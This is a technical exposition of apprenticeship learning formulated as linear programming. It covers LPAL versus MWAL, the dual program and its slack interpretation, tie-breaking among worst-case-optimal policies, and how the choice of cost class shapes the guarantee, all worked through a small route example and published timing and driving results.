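The two policies agree only in expected cost. Under the mixture, the traveller waits forever with probability 1/3, while under the stationary policy the traveller is certain to leave eventually. *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* (Syed, 2010), a doctoral thesis that covers the same material at greater length, objects that mixed policies begin with a random choice among policies. Their guarantee therefore holds only on average over that choice, and the resulting behaviour is hard to describe if the component policies differ a lot. The stationary policy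 still randomises, but it has one rule for each state.

Syed and colleagues used the conversion to build a version of MWAL called MWAL-Dual. In each round it finds the best reply by solving a linear program over occupancy measures. At the end it averages these measures and divides each state-action value by the total for its state, which gives a single stationary policy with the same guarantee as MWAL. The conversion also works on Abbeel and Ng's mixtures, and Zahavy and colleagues cite the theorem for the mixtures that their Frank-Wolfe method produces.

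### Convex in occupancies but not in policies

If every mixture has a stationary equivalent, one could try to minimise the worst-case gap directly over the action probabilities, but the gap may not be a convex function of them. A function is convex if its value midway between any two points is never above the average of its values at those points, and any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum.

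The worst-case gap is not convex in the action probabilities. Suppose a traveller waits with probability q and otherwise takes the short route. The finer equations give a time cost of q/(2 − q) and a risk cost of (1 − q)/(2 − q). Against the coin-tossing expert, the worst-case gap is 1/6 at q = 0 and 0 at q = 1/2, with an average of 1/12, or about 0.083. At the midpoint, q = 1/4, the gap is 3/7 − 1/3, or about 0.095, but convexity would require it to be no higher than the average.

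Kamoutsi and colleagues call this structure the main difficulty of the problem. It disappears when occupancies replace probabilities as the variables. The gap under each basis cost is then linear in μ, so the largest of these gaps is convex, and the admissible μ form a polytope.

### Building the program

The remaining obstacle is the maximum, since a linear program needs a linear objective. The standard remedy is the epigraph step, which introduces an extra variable ε and requires it to be at least as large as every gap. If m_i is the expert's expected cost under c_i, the program is:

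minimise ε over μ and ε, subject to

- ⟨μ, c_i⟩ − m_i ≤ ε for each i = 1, …, k,
- the flow constraint for each state s,
- μ(s, a) ≥ 0 for each state-action pair.

At the optimum, ε equals the largest gap, because otherwise one could lower it without breaking a constraint. Its smallest value is therefore α*. ε may be negative, which matters because α* is usually more useful the further it lies below zero. The last step computes the apprentice policy by dividing the optimal μ for each state-action pair by the sum of μ over all actions in that state. Syed and colleagues call the procedure LPAL, for Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning.

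The program's only information about the expert is the k numbers m_i, so it does not use which actions the expert took in which states. It also needs every transition probability.

The linear program has |S||A| + 1 variables and, apart from nonnegativity, |S| + k constraints, where |S|, |A| and k are the numbers of states, actions and basis costs. A grid of 256 by 256 cells with four actions and 64 basis costs gives 262,145 variables and 65,600 constraints. This is large but manageable, whereas the matrix of the equivalent game would have 4^65,536 columns.

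Linear programming theory also limits how much the apprentice needs to randomise. Some optimal solution is a corner of the feasible set, where μ has at most |S| + k − 1 positive entries. Every state the apprentice visits has at least one positive entry, so a corner solution randomises in at most k − 1 states. With a single basis cost, this gives the familiar result that a decision process has a deterministic optimal policy.

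### The route example solved in full

The variables are ε and the occupancies x (waiting), y (short route), v (long route) and z (final state), with the flow constraints x/2 + y + v = 1/2 and z = y + v. The expert's time and risk costs are both 1/3, so the program is to minimise ε subject to these two equations, nonnegativity and

x + v/2 − 1/3 ≤ ε (time),
y − 1/3 ≤ ε (risk).

Substituting v = 1/2 − x/2 − y turns the time cost into 1/4 + 3x/4 − y/2. Waiting raises this cost, does not reduce risk and lowers the maximum possible y, so the optimal x is 0. The program then minimises the larger of 1/4 − y/2 and y. The first falls as y grows and the second rises, so the minimum is where they are equal, at y = 1/6.

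| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Waiting, x | 0 |
| Short route, y | 1/6 |
| Long route, v | 1/3 |
| Final state, z | 1/2 |
| Time cost and risk cost | 1/6 each |
| Optimal ε = α* | −1/6 |

The total occupancy of the start is 1/2. Dividing the occupancy of each action there by this total gives the apprentice a probability of 1/3 of taking the short route and 2/3 of taking the long route, as in the solution of the game.

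The solution is also unique. Under the adversary's optimal weights, 2/3 on time and 1/3 on risk, every policy has a weighted cost of 1/6 + x/2. An optimal policy must therefore have x = 0 and both costs equal to 1/6, which fixes y, v and z. The same weights are part of the dual program's solution.

### Errors in the expert's costs

In practice the designer estimates the m_i by averaging discounted costs over recorded demonstrations. Suppose each estimate is within η of the truth. The program then works with gaps that are off by at most η for every policy, and the effect on the guarantee takes two steps:

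1. The policy that is truly best has a true gap of α*, so its estimated gap is at most α* + η. The program's optimum is no larger than that.
2. The true gap of the policy that the program returns is at most η above its estimated gap.

Hence

ρ_true(π_A) ≤ ρ_true(π_E) + α* + 2η.

A solver that stops within τ of the optimum adds τ to the right-hand side.

In the route example, suppose the estimates are 0.05 too low for time and 0.05 too high for risk. The expert then appears quicker and more reckless than it is, so the program raises the probability of the short route from 0.33 to 0.47. It reports a gap of −0.15, but the true gap, which comes from the risk cost, is −0.10. This is 0.067 worse than the true optimum, within the 0.10 that the bound allows. If both estimates were too high by the same amount, the apprentice would not change, and only the reported ε would be wrong.

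### Running times

Syed and colleagues timed the program against three versions of MWAL on square grids. The agent could move in four directions, and each move had a 30% chance of sending it to a random cell. They divided each grid into square regions, with one basis reward for being in each region, and drew a sparse set of true weights at random. The expert was optimal for those weights. They measured how long each algorithm took to find a policy that earned at least 95% of the expert's true reward.

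The versions of MWAL differ in how they find the best reply in each round. Value iteration repeatedly updates an estimate of the value of each state, policy iteration alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, and MWAL-Dual calls a linear-programming solver. With 64 regions, the average times over ten trials, in seconds, were:

| Grid | MWAL, value iteration | MWAL, policy iteration | MWAL-Dual | LPAL |
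|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 47 | 1.5 |
| 24 × 24 | 14.5 | 10.3 | 90 | 1.6 |
| 32 × 32 | 27.2 | 15.0 | 247 | 2.8 |
| 48 × 48 | 61.4 | 35.3 | 792 | 8.6 |
| 64 × 64 | 114 | 85.3 | 3,652 | 30.5 |
| 128 × 128 | 406 | 308 | 4,953 | 80.2 |
| 256 × 256 | 1,874 | 1,470 | 29,989 | 589 |

LPAL is the fastest throughout, but it is only about 2.5 to 7 times as fast as policy iteration, with the smallest advantage on the largest grid. MWAL-Dual took more than eight hours on that grid, which the paper attributes to the overhead of calling the solver in every round. LPAL calls it once.

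The worst-case bound on a typical solver's running time grows as the 3.5th power of the problem's size. Doubling the side of the grid quadruples that size, so it could multiply the time by 128. In practice, doubling the side from 128 to 256 multiplied the time by about 7.

The paper's headline figure of two orders of magnitude needs many basis rewards. On the 48 by 48 grid, the times in seconds were:

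| Regions | MWAL, value iteration | MWAL, policy iteration | MWAL-Dual | LPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 61 | 35 | 792 | 8.6 |
| 144 | 136 | 80 | 800 | 11.4 |
| 256 | 244 | 150 | 816 | 16.9 |
| 576 | 575 | 352 | 847 | 16.3 |
| 2,304 | 2,321 | 1,402 | 1,128 | 11.1 |

In the last row every cell is its own region, and LPAL is 126 times as fast as MWAL with policy iteration. The time for MWAL with value iteration rises almost in proportion to the number of regions, which suggests that most of it is spent evaluating each policy under every basis reward separately. These separate evaluations are avoidable, because each basis value is an inner product once a policy's occupancy measure is available. MWAL-Dual works this way and slows down by less than half over the same range, so part of LPAL's lead comes from how Syed and colleagues implemented its competitors. LPAL itself gets faster again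 at the end of the range, and they guess that the additional constraints make the program easier to solve.

These tests measure only computing time. The authors gave each algorithm the expert's exact basis values instead of estimates from demonstrations. Since the expert was optimal for the true weights, α* was 0 and no policy could do better than the expert in the worst case.

### The driving test

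To see what happens with poorer experts, Syed and colleagues went back to the three-lane highway, with its basis rewards for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They designed three experts, each optimal for one basis reward and mediocre on the others.

| Expert | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 1.1 | 10 |
| Avoid | Slow | 0 | 10 |
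| Road | Slow | 1.1 | 0 |

When all the true weight is on the expert's speciality, LPAL, MWAL and the expert score the same. The authors then drew 10,000 sets of weights at random. The average scores below are unnormalised rewards with a discount of 0.9, so higher is better.

| Expert | Expert's score | LPAL | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoid | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

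Both algorithms improve on every expert, but MWAL improves roughly 2.6 to 3.6 times as much as LPAL. This is surprising because the two have the same guarantee and LPAL solves the problem exactly.

A policy's reward is linear in the weights, so its average over random weights is its reward under the average weights. If the draws treat the three basis rewards alike, the test measures how well each policy does when speed, collisions and road-keeping count equally. The random weights cannot have summed to 1, since then no policy could average more than 6.7, but their scale does not affect the ranking. MWAL does well on this measure, although neither algorithm is designed to optimise it.

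### Ties

As in the 2007 experiment, α* is 0 for the fast expert, because no policy can beat top speed. Any policy that also drives at top speed and is no worse than the expert on collisions and road-keeping achieves this value. Some of these policies crash as often as the expert and others hardly ever crash, but all are optimal solutions to the program. Syed and colleagues describe LPAL's poor performance as a failure to break ties well among several policies that are better than the expert's.

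In the route example, optimal policies tie when the expert always waits, though not when the expert tosses a coin. The expert who always waits has a time cost of 1 and a risk cost of 0. No policy can have a negative risk cost, so α* = 0, and every policy that avoids the short route attains it. The expert's own policy is one of these. Another takes the long route immediately, which lowers the time cost to 1/4 without adding risk. A solver may return either policy, or anything in between.

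MWAL avoids this problem here. Its weights start at 1/2 each, and the long route is the best reply whenever the time weight is positive and below 2/3. On that route the apprentice does much better than the expert on time and no better on risk, so the time weight falls but never reaches zero. The long route therefore remains the best reply in every round.

This weakness is common in planning for the worst case. Iancu and Trichakis (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization*, point out that a solution can be optimal in the worst case but not Pareto optimal, meaning that another solution is at least as good in every case and better in some. They also show how to find Pareto-optimal solutions by solving problems no harder than the original.

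For the apprentice, it is enough to solve a second linear program that keeps the flow constraints, requires every gap to be at most α*, and minimises the sum of the basis costs. No policy can be at least as good as the result on every basis cost and better on one, because it would satisfy the same constraints with a smaller sum. With the waiting expert, this program selects the long route. In the driving test, it would maximise the equally weighted reward among policies that are optimal in the worst case. MWAL also appears to have been optimal in the worst case, to the printed precision, so LPAL with this extra step should have scored at least as well as MWAL.

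Syed's thesis offers a more specific explanation of MWAL's lead. A policy is lexicographically optimal if it minimises the largest gap, then has the smallest second-largest gap among the policies that do so, and so on. One can compute such a policy with a sequence of linear programs. MWAL tends towards such a policy, although this is not its explicit objective, because it gives larger weights to the basis costs on which the apprentice has done worse.

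Syed proves that, with a suitable step size and exact best replies, the multiplicative-weights method reaches a lexicographic optimum if the gaps at that optimum are all different. The last round's policy is then eventually optimal by itself, so no mixture is needed. The waiting expert meets this condition, with gaps of 0 and −3/4, but the coin-tossing expert does not, since both gaps are −1/6.

Without the condition, the method can miss the lexicographic optimum. Syed constructs games with three basis rewards in which the learner could double its payoff on the third without reducing its payoff on the other two, but the adversary's weight on the third shrinks so fast that the learner's best replies soon stop depending on it. Keeping every weight above a fixed minimum might fix this. Syed only speculates that the lexicographic property explains the driving results. The property fits those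 results well, but the thesis does not report whether the gaps in the simulator meet the condition.

Syed and colleagues recommend LPAL for problems with many states or basis rewards, and MWAL when the designer suspects the expert is far from optimal. The second linear program weakens the case for MWAL because it needs only one more call to the solver and does not depend on a condition the designer cannot check in advance.

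It cannot help when the tied policies have identical basis costs. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, tested a version of LPAL that penalises departures from the demonstrator's totals in either direction. Their grid had white cells, red cells and an exit, and the only demonstration stayed on white cells. The apprentice also avoided red cells, but it acted very randomly and did not always reach the exit quickly. Leaving sooner than the demonstrator would have meant less time on white cells, which this version penalises. Many wandering routes match the demonstrator's totals, and they are equally good under every cost in the class, so a designer who prefers one of them has to add a basis cost that differs between them.

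## The dual program: what the adversary's weights and values mean

Linear program solvers usually return the multipliers of the constraints along with the solution. In the route example, the multipliers of the time and risk inequalities are 2/3 and 1/3, which are also the adversary's optimal weights in Syed and Schapire's game. Kamoutsi and colleagues derived the full dual of the apprenticeship program. Its solution consists of a cost function from the class and a value for each state. They also proved how this cost function relates to the expert and the apprentice.

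### Deriving the dual

The original program minimises ε over μ ≥ 0 and ε, subject to one inequality for each basis cost and one flow constraint for each state. The Lagrangian replaces these constraints with penalties, and an adversary chooses the size of each penalty.

For each basis cost c_i, the Lagrangian adds the penalty w_i · (⟨μ, c_i⟩ − m_i − ε) to the objective, and the opponent chooses the weight w_i ≥ 0. If μ and ε violate the constraint ⟨μ, c_i⟩ − m_i ≤ ε, the bracket is positive and the opponent can make the penalty arbitrarily large by increasing w_i. If they satisfy it, the largest possible penalty is zero.

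For each state, the Lagrangian adds u(s) times the amount by which μ misses the flow constraint. It helps to divide the constraint by 1 − γ first, so that the term is

u(s) · ( ν_0(s) − [ Σ_a μ(s, a) − γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) μ(s′, a′) ] / (1 − γ) ).

Here u(s) may have either sign, because an equation can fail in either direction.

If the opponent moves last, minimising the Lagrangian over μ and ε gives α*, since any broken constraint is infinitely expensive. Linear programming duality allows the opponent to move first without changing the value. To see what the opponent should then do, we collect the terms that contain ε and those that contain each μ(s, a). The Lagrangian becomes

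ε · (1 − Σ_i w_i) + Σ_{s,a} μ(s, a) σ(s, a) + ⟨ν_0, u⟩ − Σ_i w_i m_i,

where c_w = w_1 c_1 + … + w_k c_k and

σ(s, a) = c_w(s, a) − [ u(s) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) u(s′) ] / (1 − γ).

Now ε can be any number. Unless its coefficient is zero, the apprentice can push the total to minus infinity, so the opponent has to choose weights that sum to 1. This is why the multipliers form a cost in the class C. Each μ(s, a) can be any nonnegative number, so the opponent also has to keep every σ(s, a) at zero or above, and the apprentice's best reply then makes the middle sum zero. What remains is the dual program:

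maximise ⟨ν_0, u⟩ − ρ_w(π_E) over u and w, subject to

- σ(s, a) ≥ 0 for each state-action pair,
- w_i ≥ 0 for each i, and w_1 + … + w_k = 1.

Here ρ_w(π_E) = Σ_i w_i m_i is the expert's expected cost under c_w. The dual has |S| + k variables, and its optimal value is α*.

### Slack and the Bellman equation

Multiplying σ(s, a) ≥ 0 by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

u(s) ≤ (1 − γ) c_w(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) u(s′) for every action a.

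The optimal value function V*_w satisfies a stricter condition, the Bellman equation, in which V*_w(s) equals the smallest of these right-hand sides with V*_w in place of u. This means the lowest expected cost from a state is the cost of the best action now plus the lowest expected cost afterwards. The dual constraint relaxes this equation to an inequality. Applying the inequality repeatedly along an optimal policy shows that u cannot exceed V*_w in any state, and the objective pushes u up towards V*_w.

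The number σ(s, a) is the slack of the pair (s, a). When u is the optimal value function, (1 − γ) σ(s, a) is the extra expected cost of taking action a once in state s and acting optimally from then on. An optimal action has slack 0 and is called tight.

If we weight the slacks by how often a policy visits each pair, we get the policy's total slack. Because μ_π satisfies the flow constraints, the terms with u collapse to ⟨ν_0, u⟩, and

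⟨μ_π, σ⟩ = ρ_w(π) − ⟨ν_0, u⟩ for every policy π.

Applying this identity to the expert shows that the dual objective is −⟨μ_E, σ⟩, the negative of the expert's total slack. Solving the dual program therefore means finding the cost in C and the values that minimise this slack.

The identity requires only the expert's occupancy measure. As Kamoutsi and colleagues note, the expert's policy can be arbitrarily complicated and may even depend on the whole history of the process. They contrast their dual with the linear program that Ng and Russell proposed for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, which is based on dynamic programming instead of duality.

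### The ordinary pair of programs

A decision process with a known cost has its own pair of programs, and the apprenticeship pair changes only a little of each.

| | Known cost c | Unknown cost in C |
|---|---|---|
| Over occupancies | Minimise ⟨μ, c⟩ | Minimise ε, with every gap at most ε |
| Over values | Maximise ⟨ν_0, u⟩ | Maximise ⟨ν_0, u⟩ − ρ_w(π_E), choosing w as well |
| Condition on slack | c replaces c_w, slack ≥ 0 | Slack ≥ 0 |
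| Optimal value | The lowest expected cost | α* |

With a single basis cost there is nothing to choose in w, and the two columns differ only by a constant, the expert's cost.

Most of the literature on decision processes treats the program over values as the original and the program over occupancies as its dual. Syed and colleagues follow this convention in referring to the "Dual LP" method, which gives MWAL-Dual its name. In apprenticeship learning the occupancy program came first, so here "the dual" means the program over u and w.

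For a known cost, Junca and Leiva link the two programs through a test of optimality. A policy is optimal if and only if some u gives every pair nonnegative slack and gives the policy zero total slack. This condition, called complementary slackness, means that the policy uses only tight actions.

### The dual of the route example

Let w be the weight on time, and let u and e be the values of the start and the final state. The final state leads back to itself at no cost, so its constraint is e ≤ e/2, or e ≤ 0. The other three constraints are

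- waiting: u ≤ w/2 + u/2, which is u ≤ w,
- the short route: u ≤ (1 − w)/2 + e/2,
- the long route: u ≤ w/4 + e/2.

The coin-tossing expert's cost is 1/3 for every w, so the objective is u − 1/3. The best e is 0, and u is then the smaller of (1 − w)/2 and w/4. The adversary faced the same choice when it moved first in the game, so the best weight is again w = 2/3, which gives u = 1/6 and a dual value of −1/6. This equals α* from the occupancy program, which proves that both programs' solutions are optimal.

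| Action | Cost under w = (2/3, 1/3) | Slack | Expert's occupancy | Contribution to total slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Short route | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Long route | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the final state | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

Under this cost, the expert is suboptimal only because it waits. Both routes are equally good, and a traveller who waits once and then leaves incurs 1/4 more cost than one who leaves at once.

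The weights also measure how sensitive α* is to the expert's basis costs. If the i-th basis cost m_i rises by a small amount, α* falls by w_i times that amount, because the apprentice has an easier benchmark to beat. In the earlier example with faulty estimates, the time estimate was 0.05 too low and the risk estimate 0.05 too high. Together these errors raised the optimum by 2/3 · 0.05 − 1/3 · 0.05, or about 0.017, from the true α* of −0.167 to the computed value of −0.15. A designer who can measure only one basis cost more precisely can use the weights to decide which.

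### When the expert is optimal

Suppose that the expert is optimal for the true cost, and that the true cost is in C. Then α* = 0, since a negative value would mean that the apprentice beats an optimal policy under the true cost.

Kamoutsi and colleagues prove that the dual solutions are then exactly the costs in C for which the expert is optimal, each paired with its value function.

1. Let (u, w) be a dual solution. Its value is 0, so the expert's total slack is 0, and by the identity ρ_w(π_E) = ⟨ν_0, u⟩. Every other policy has nonnegative total slack, so its cost is at least ⟨ν_0, u⟩ too. Hence the expert is optimal for c_w.
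2. Let the expert be optimal for some c_w in C, and take u = V*_w. The Bellman equation makes every slack nonnegative. Since ⟨ν_0, V*_w⟩ is the lowest cost that any policy reaches under c_w, it equals ρ_w(π_E), and the dual value is 0. This is the best possible, so (u, w) is a dual solution.

In the first direction, u has to equal V*_w only in states where the process can start and states that an optimal policy reaches from there. Elsewhere, u may be lower without affecting the objective. Kamoutsi and colleagues avoid this by assuming in their proofs that the process can start in every state.

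Junca and Leiva extend the result from weighted averages to any convex class of costs. They call the set of costs for which the expert is optimal the inverse-feasible set. The traditional goal of inverse reinforcement learning is to find a member of this set, so when the expert is optimal, solving the linear program also achieves that goal. It does not identify which member is the true cost. For the traveller who always takes the short route, any weight w on time from 2/3 to 1 gives a dual solution, with u(start) = (1 − w)/2, and a solver may return any of these solutions. Junca and Leiva choose among them using a prior guess at the cost.

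Some members of the set explain very little. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use the same two conditions for rewards, requiring nonnegative slack and equal values for the two programs. They note that a reward that is the same for every state and action always meets both conditions, although it favours no policy over any other.

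They address part of this ambiguity by using several demonstrators, including bad ones. For each demonstrator, the designer declares an upper bound δ on how far it is from optimal, and the total slack for that demonstrator must then be at most δ instead of zero. The candidate rewards are those that satisfy the conditions for every demonstrator.

In the time-and-risk example, observing an optimal traveller who always takes the short route restricts w to between 2/3 and 1. Suppose the designer also observes the coin-tosser and knows that its cost is within 0.2 of the lowest possible. Then the smaller of (1 − w)/2 and w/4 must be at least 1/3 − 0.2, which restricts w to between 0.53 and 0.73. Combining the two restrictions leaves w between 0.67 and 0.73, so observing a poor demonstrator has narrowed the range to a fifth of its former width. This result depends entirely on the declared bound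 of 0.2 being right.

### When the expert is not optimal

Every apprentice policy is optimal for the dual cost, so the dual solution explains the apprentice's behaviour. It cannot explain the expert's behaviour if no cost in C makes the expert optimal.

To prove this, let (u, w) be a dual solution and let π_A be an apprentice policy with gaps g_1, …, g_k. The weighted average of the gaps is ρ_w(π_A) − ρ_w(π_E). By the identity, this equals ⟨μ_A, σ⟩ + ⟨ν_0, u⟩ − ρ_w(π_E), and the last two terms are the dual value α*. Since the weights sum to 1, we can write the result as

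Σ_i w_i (α* − g_i) + ⟨μ_A, σ⟩ = 0... 

with one sign to watch: no gap of an apprentice policy exceeds α*, so neither term can be negative, and both must be zero.

Since the apprentice's total slack is zero, it uses only tight actions and is optimal for c_w. Since the weighted differences α* − g_i are zero, the adversary puts weight only on basis costs where the apprentice's gap is exactly α*. These are the complementary slackness conditions for the apprenticeship program. In the route example, the apprentice never waits because waiting has slack 1/2, and both of its gaps are −1/6 because both weights are positive.

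The dual weights therefore don't reliably indicate what an imperfect expert wants. The dual solution would still be 2/3 and 1/3 if the coin-tosser cared only about risk or only about time.

### What a negative α* reveals

For fixed weights, the best u in the dual is the optimal value function, and ⟨ν_0, u⟩ is then ρ*_w, the lowest cost any policy reaches under c_w. So the dual program reduces to a choice of weights:

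α* = max over w of [ρ*_w − ρ_w(π_E)] = −min over w of [ρ_w(π_E) − ρ*_w].

The bracket on the right is the expert's shortfall from optimal under c_w. It is never negative, and some w attains its minimum because the set of weights is closed and bounded. Hence α* is negative exactly when the expert is suboptimal for every cost in C, and |α*| is the expert's smallest shortfall over those costs. The coin-tosser's shortfall is 1/3 if only time or only risk matters, and it reaches its minimum of 1/6 at w = 2/3.

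By the definition of the gap, α* is negative exactly when some policy costs less than the expert on every basis cost, as Syed and Schapire noticed. Duality implies that either such a policy exists or some weighting of the basis costs makes the expert optimal, but not both.

An α* of zero is weak evidence that the expert is good, because it only requires the expert to be optimal for one cost in the class. The traveller who always waits has α* = 0 because waiting is optimal when only risk matters. A designer can also cause this accidentally by including a constant basis cost. Every policy is optimal for that cost, so α* is zero for every expert, however bad.

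A negative α* is hard to interpret for a different reason. It means that the expert and the class do not fit together, but either could be at fault. Suppose the long route has a toll that the designer left off the list. The toll cost is 1 for the long route and 0 for everything else, and the coin-tosser's true weights are 1/5 on time, 2/5 on risk and 2/5 on the toll. Waiting then costs 1/5, the short route 2/5 and the long route 1/2. The expected cost is 1/5 for waiting for ever or taking the short route at once, and 1/4 for the long route, so the coin-tosser is optimal.

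The program with only time and risk receives the same numbers as before, 1/3 and 1/3, so it returns the same policy and the same α* of −1/6. The designer would therefore expect an improvement of 1/6, but under the true cost that policy costs 7/30, which is 1/30 more than the expert's. If the list also included the toll, α* would be 0.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, describe this weakness in terms of the recovered cost. Apprenticeship learning has to encode the expert as a cost in C, and if no cost in C explains the expert's behaviour well, a policy derived from that encoding will not imitate the expert.

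Outside knowledge of how close the expert is to optimal, which demonstrations alone don't provide, can sometimes show that the true cost is not in C. If the true cost is in C and the expert is within δ of optimal, then −α* is at most δ. So a designer who is confident that the coin-tosser is within 0.1 of optimal, and who finds that α* is −1/6, can conclude that the true cost is not in C.

### The saddle-point form

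The dual has one inequality for every state-action pair, and the occupancy program has one equation for every state. For large problems both are unmanageable. Kamoutsi and colleagues therefore return to the Lagrangian, where the constraints are penalties. With weights that sum to 1, it is

L(μ, u, w) = ⟨μ − μ_E, σ⟩,

which is the apprentice's total slack minus the expert's. The problem becomes

α* = min over μ of max over (u, w) of L(μ, u, w),

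where μ is any probability distribution over state-action pairs, w is any set of weights, and every u(s) lies between −1 and 1. The function is bilinear: it is linear in μ when u and w are fixed, and linear in u and w when μ is fixed. A solution is a saddle point, at which neither side gains by changing its own variables alone. Together, the solutions of the occupancy program and its dual form one. If the expert is optimal for the true cost, the expert's occupancy measure, the true weights and the true value function also form one.

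In this form μ no longer has to satisfy the flow constraints, because the adversary enforces them through u. For example, a distribution that puts all its weight on the final state, as if the traveller had started there, has no time or risk cost, so both gaps appear to be −1/3. But it violates the flow constraints by 1 at the start and by 1 at the end, in opposite directions. By setting u to 1 at the start and −1 at the end, the adversary adds a penalty of 2, which outweighs the apparent advantage.

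A lemma in the same paper shows that values between −1 and 1 give a large enough penalty. Any distribution μ yields a policy by the usual division, and the occupancy measure of this policy differs from μ, summed over all pairs, by no more than the total violation of the flow constraints. Since costs lie between −1 and 1, the policy's true gap exceeds the apparent gap of μ by at most the same amount. This amount is the penalty that the adversary can impose, so a μ that solves the saddle-point problem always yields an apprentice policy. Kamoutsi and colleagues build on this form to derive an algorithm that works from random samples.

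### Recovering the cost and optimising it afresh

The apprentice policy is optimal for the dual cost, but other policies are too, and some of them do worse than the expert. A standard planner given only the dual cost may therefore return one of these worse policies.

In the route example, the dual cost makes both routes cost 1/6, so a planner may return either, or any mixture.

| Policy | Cost under the dual cost | Time gap | Risk gap | Worst-case gap |
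|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice (short route with probability 1/3) | 1/6 | −1/6 | −1/6 | −1/6 |
| Always long | 1/6 | −1/12 | −1/3 | −1/12 |
| Always short | 1/6 | −1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

A planner that returns a deterministic policy and breaks ties by action order would take the short route every time. If the traveller cares only about risk, this policy is worse than the expert by 1/6, even though the dual solution and the planner's policy are both optimal. The weighted average of the policy's gaps is still −1/6, as it must be for any policy that is optimal for the dual cost. But the guarantee requires every gap to be small, and a large gap on a basis cost with a small weight barely changes the average.

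No cost function of the state and action, inside the class or outside it, has this apprentice policy as its only optimum. The policy mixes the short and long routes, and its cost is the average of theirs, so any cost function that makes the mixture optimal must make both routes optimal too. Zahavy and colleagues show that convex decision problems in general, which include apprenticeship learning, have goals that a single fixed reward function cannot express.

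The same mistake occurs with constrained decision processes, in which an agent maximises one reward while keeping others above set thresholds. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that every optimal policy maximises the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers, but a policy that maximises this Lagrangian need not be optimal. *ReLOAD* (2023) calls the mistake the "scalarization fallacy". The optimal policy of a constrained process may have to randomise, which a single fixed reward never requires. The paper mentions an exception for thresholds close to the highest or lowest attainable value, where one reward dominates and the combined reward gives nearly the right policy. Similarly, when the traveller always takes the short route, that route is the only optimal policy for any dual weight strictly between 2/3 and 1, so a planner will find it.

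The simplest precaution is to keep the policy from the occupancy program, which the solver computes anyway. If the policy must be recoverable from the cost, one can change the objective to make the optimum unique. Ho and Ermon subtract the policy's causal entropy, a discounted measure of how random its actions are. The objective is then strictly convex in the occupancy measure, so each cost has only one optimal occupancy measure. They describe inverse reinforcement learning as finding the cost coordinate of a saddle point, and planning as finding the policy coordinate. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses strict convexity in the same way to show that a constrained problem has the same solution as an unconstrained one whose reward includes the optimal multipliers.

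Adding an entropy term with coefficient 0.1 to the route example lowers the dual weight on time from 0.667 to 0.622. With the entropy term included, the unique optimal policy for this cost takes the short route with probability 0.336, takes the long route with probability 0.656, and waits with probability 0.008. Its worst-case gap is −0.165, close to the optimum of −0.167. But if the planner omits the entropy term, a time weight of 0.622 makes the long route the only optimal choice, and the worst-case gap is −0.083, half the advantage the apprentice could have had.

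## What the guarantee covers: four choices of cost class

The apprentice policy costs at most α* more than the expert's policy under every cost in the class C. A larger class extends this guarantee to more costs, but it also gives the adversary more choices, so α* can only rise or stay the same. The apprentice may beat the expert by a clear margin when the class is small, but once the class is large enough it can only imitate the expert.

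In *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016) write the worst-case gap for an arbitrary cost class and recover the earlier algorithms by changing the class. As before, g_i is the apprentice's expected cost minus the expert's under the basis cost c_i. The L1 distance between two occupancy measures is the sum of their absolute differences over all state-action pairs, and ranges from 0 for identical measures to 2 for policies that never visit the same pair.

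### Known signs: the one-sided class

The default class contains all weighted averages of the basis costs, and its gap is the largest g_i. At the optimum, the learned policy's cost exceeds the expert's by at most α* on every basis cost. The objective sets no lower limit on any basis cost.

In the route example, the linear program's solution takes the short route with probability 1/3 and the long route with probability 2/3. It beats the expert by 1/6 on both time and risk, but its behaviour is quite different:

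| | Wait | Short route | Long route | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Apprentice | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Difference | −1/3 | −1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The L1 distance is 1, out of a maximum of 2. It reaches 2 if the expert always waits and the apprentice leaves at once by the long route, even though this apprentice is optimal in the worst case.

This freedom depends on which basis costs are listed, as well as on their signs. If the designer adds the earlier example's toll of 1 on the long route as a third basis cost, α* rises to 0, because the coin-tossing expert never takes that route. An apprentice policy must then avoid the long route, and neither wait nor take the short route more than the expert does. Only the expert's own policy meets all three conditions, so a one-sided class can force exact imitation.

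A negative α* also requires the weights to sum to 1, because allowing them all to be zero would rule it out, as a constant basis cost does.

### Unknown signs: the two-sided class

A designer who doesn't know whether a basis cost is good or bad can include both c_i and −c_i. Doubling the whole list produces a class of signed weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The gap becomes the largest |g_i|, so α* returns to 0, as noted earlier, and every apprentice policy matches the expert on every basis cost. This requires little extra computation, since it adds k inequalities to the linear program or changes ln k to ln 2k in the bound on MWAL's rounds.

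In the route example, the time cost of any policy is 1/4 + 3x/4 − y/2 and its risk cost is y. Setting both to 1/3 gives y = 1/3 and then x = 1/3. The flow constraints leave nothing for the long route, so the expert's behaviour is the only solution.

It is the only solution because the example is so small. Occupancy measures can vary in |S||A| − |S| independent directions, which is the number of state-action pairs minus the number of flow constraints. With four pairs and two states, there are two directions, so the totals for time and risk determine the occupancy measure. The 256 by 256 grid in Syed and colleagues' timing tests has 196,608 directions and only 64 basis costs, so many policies can share the expert's totals.

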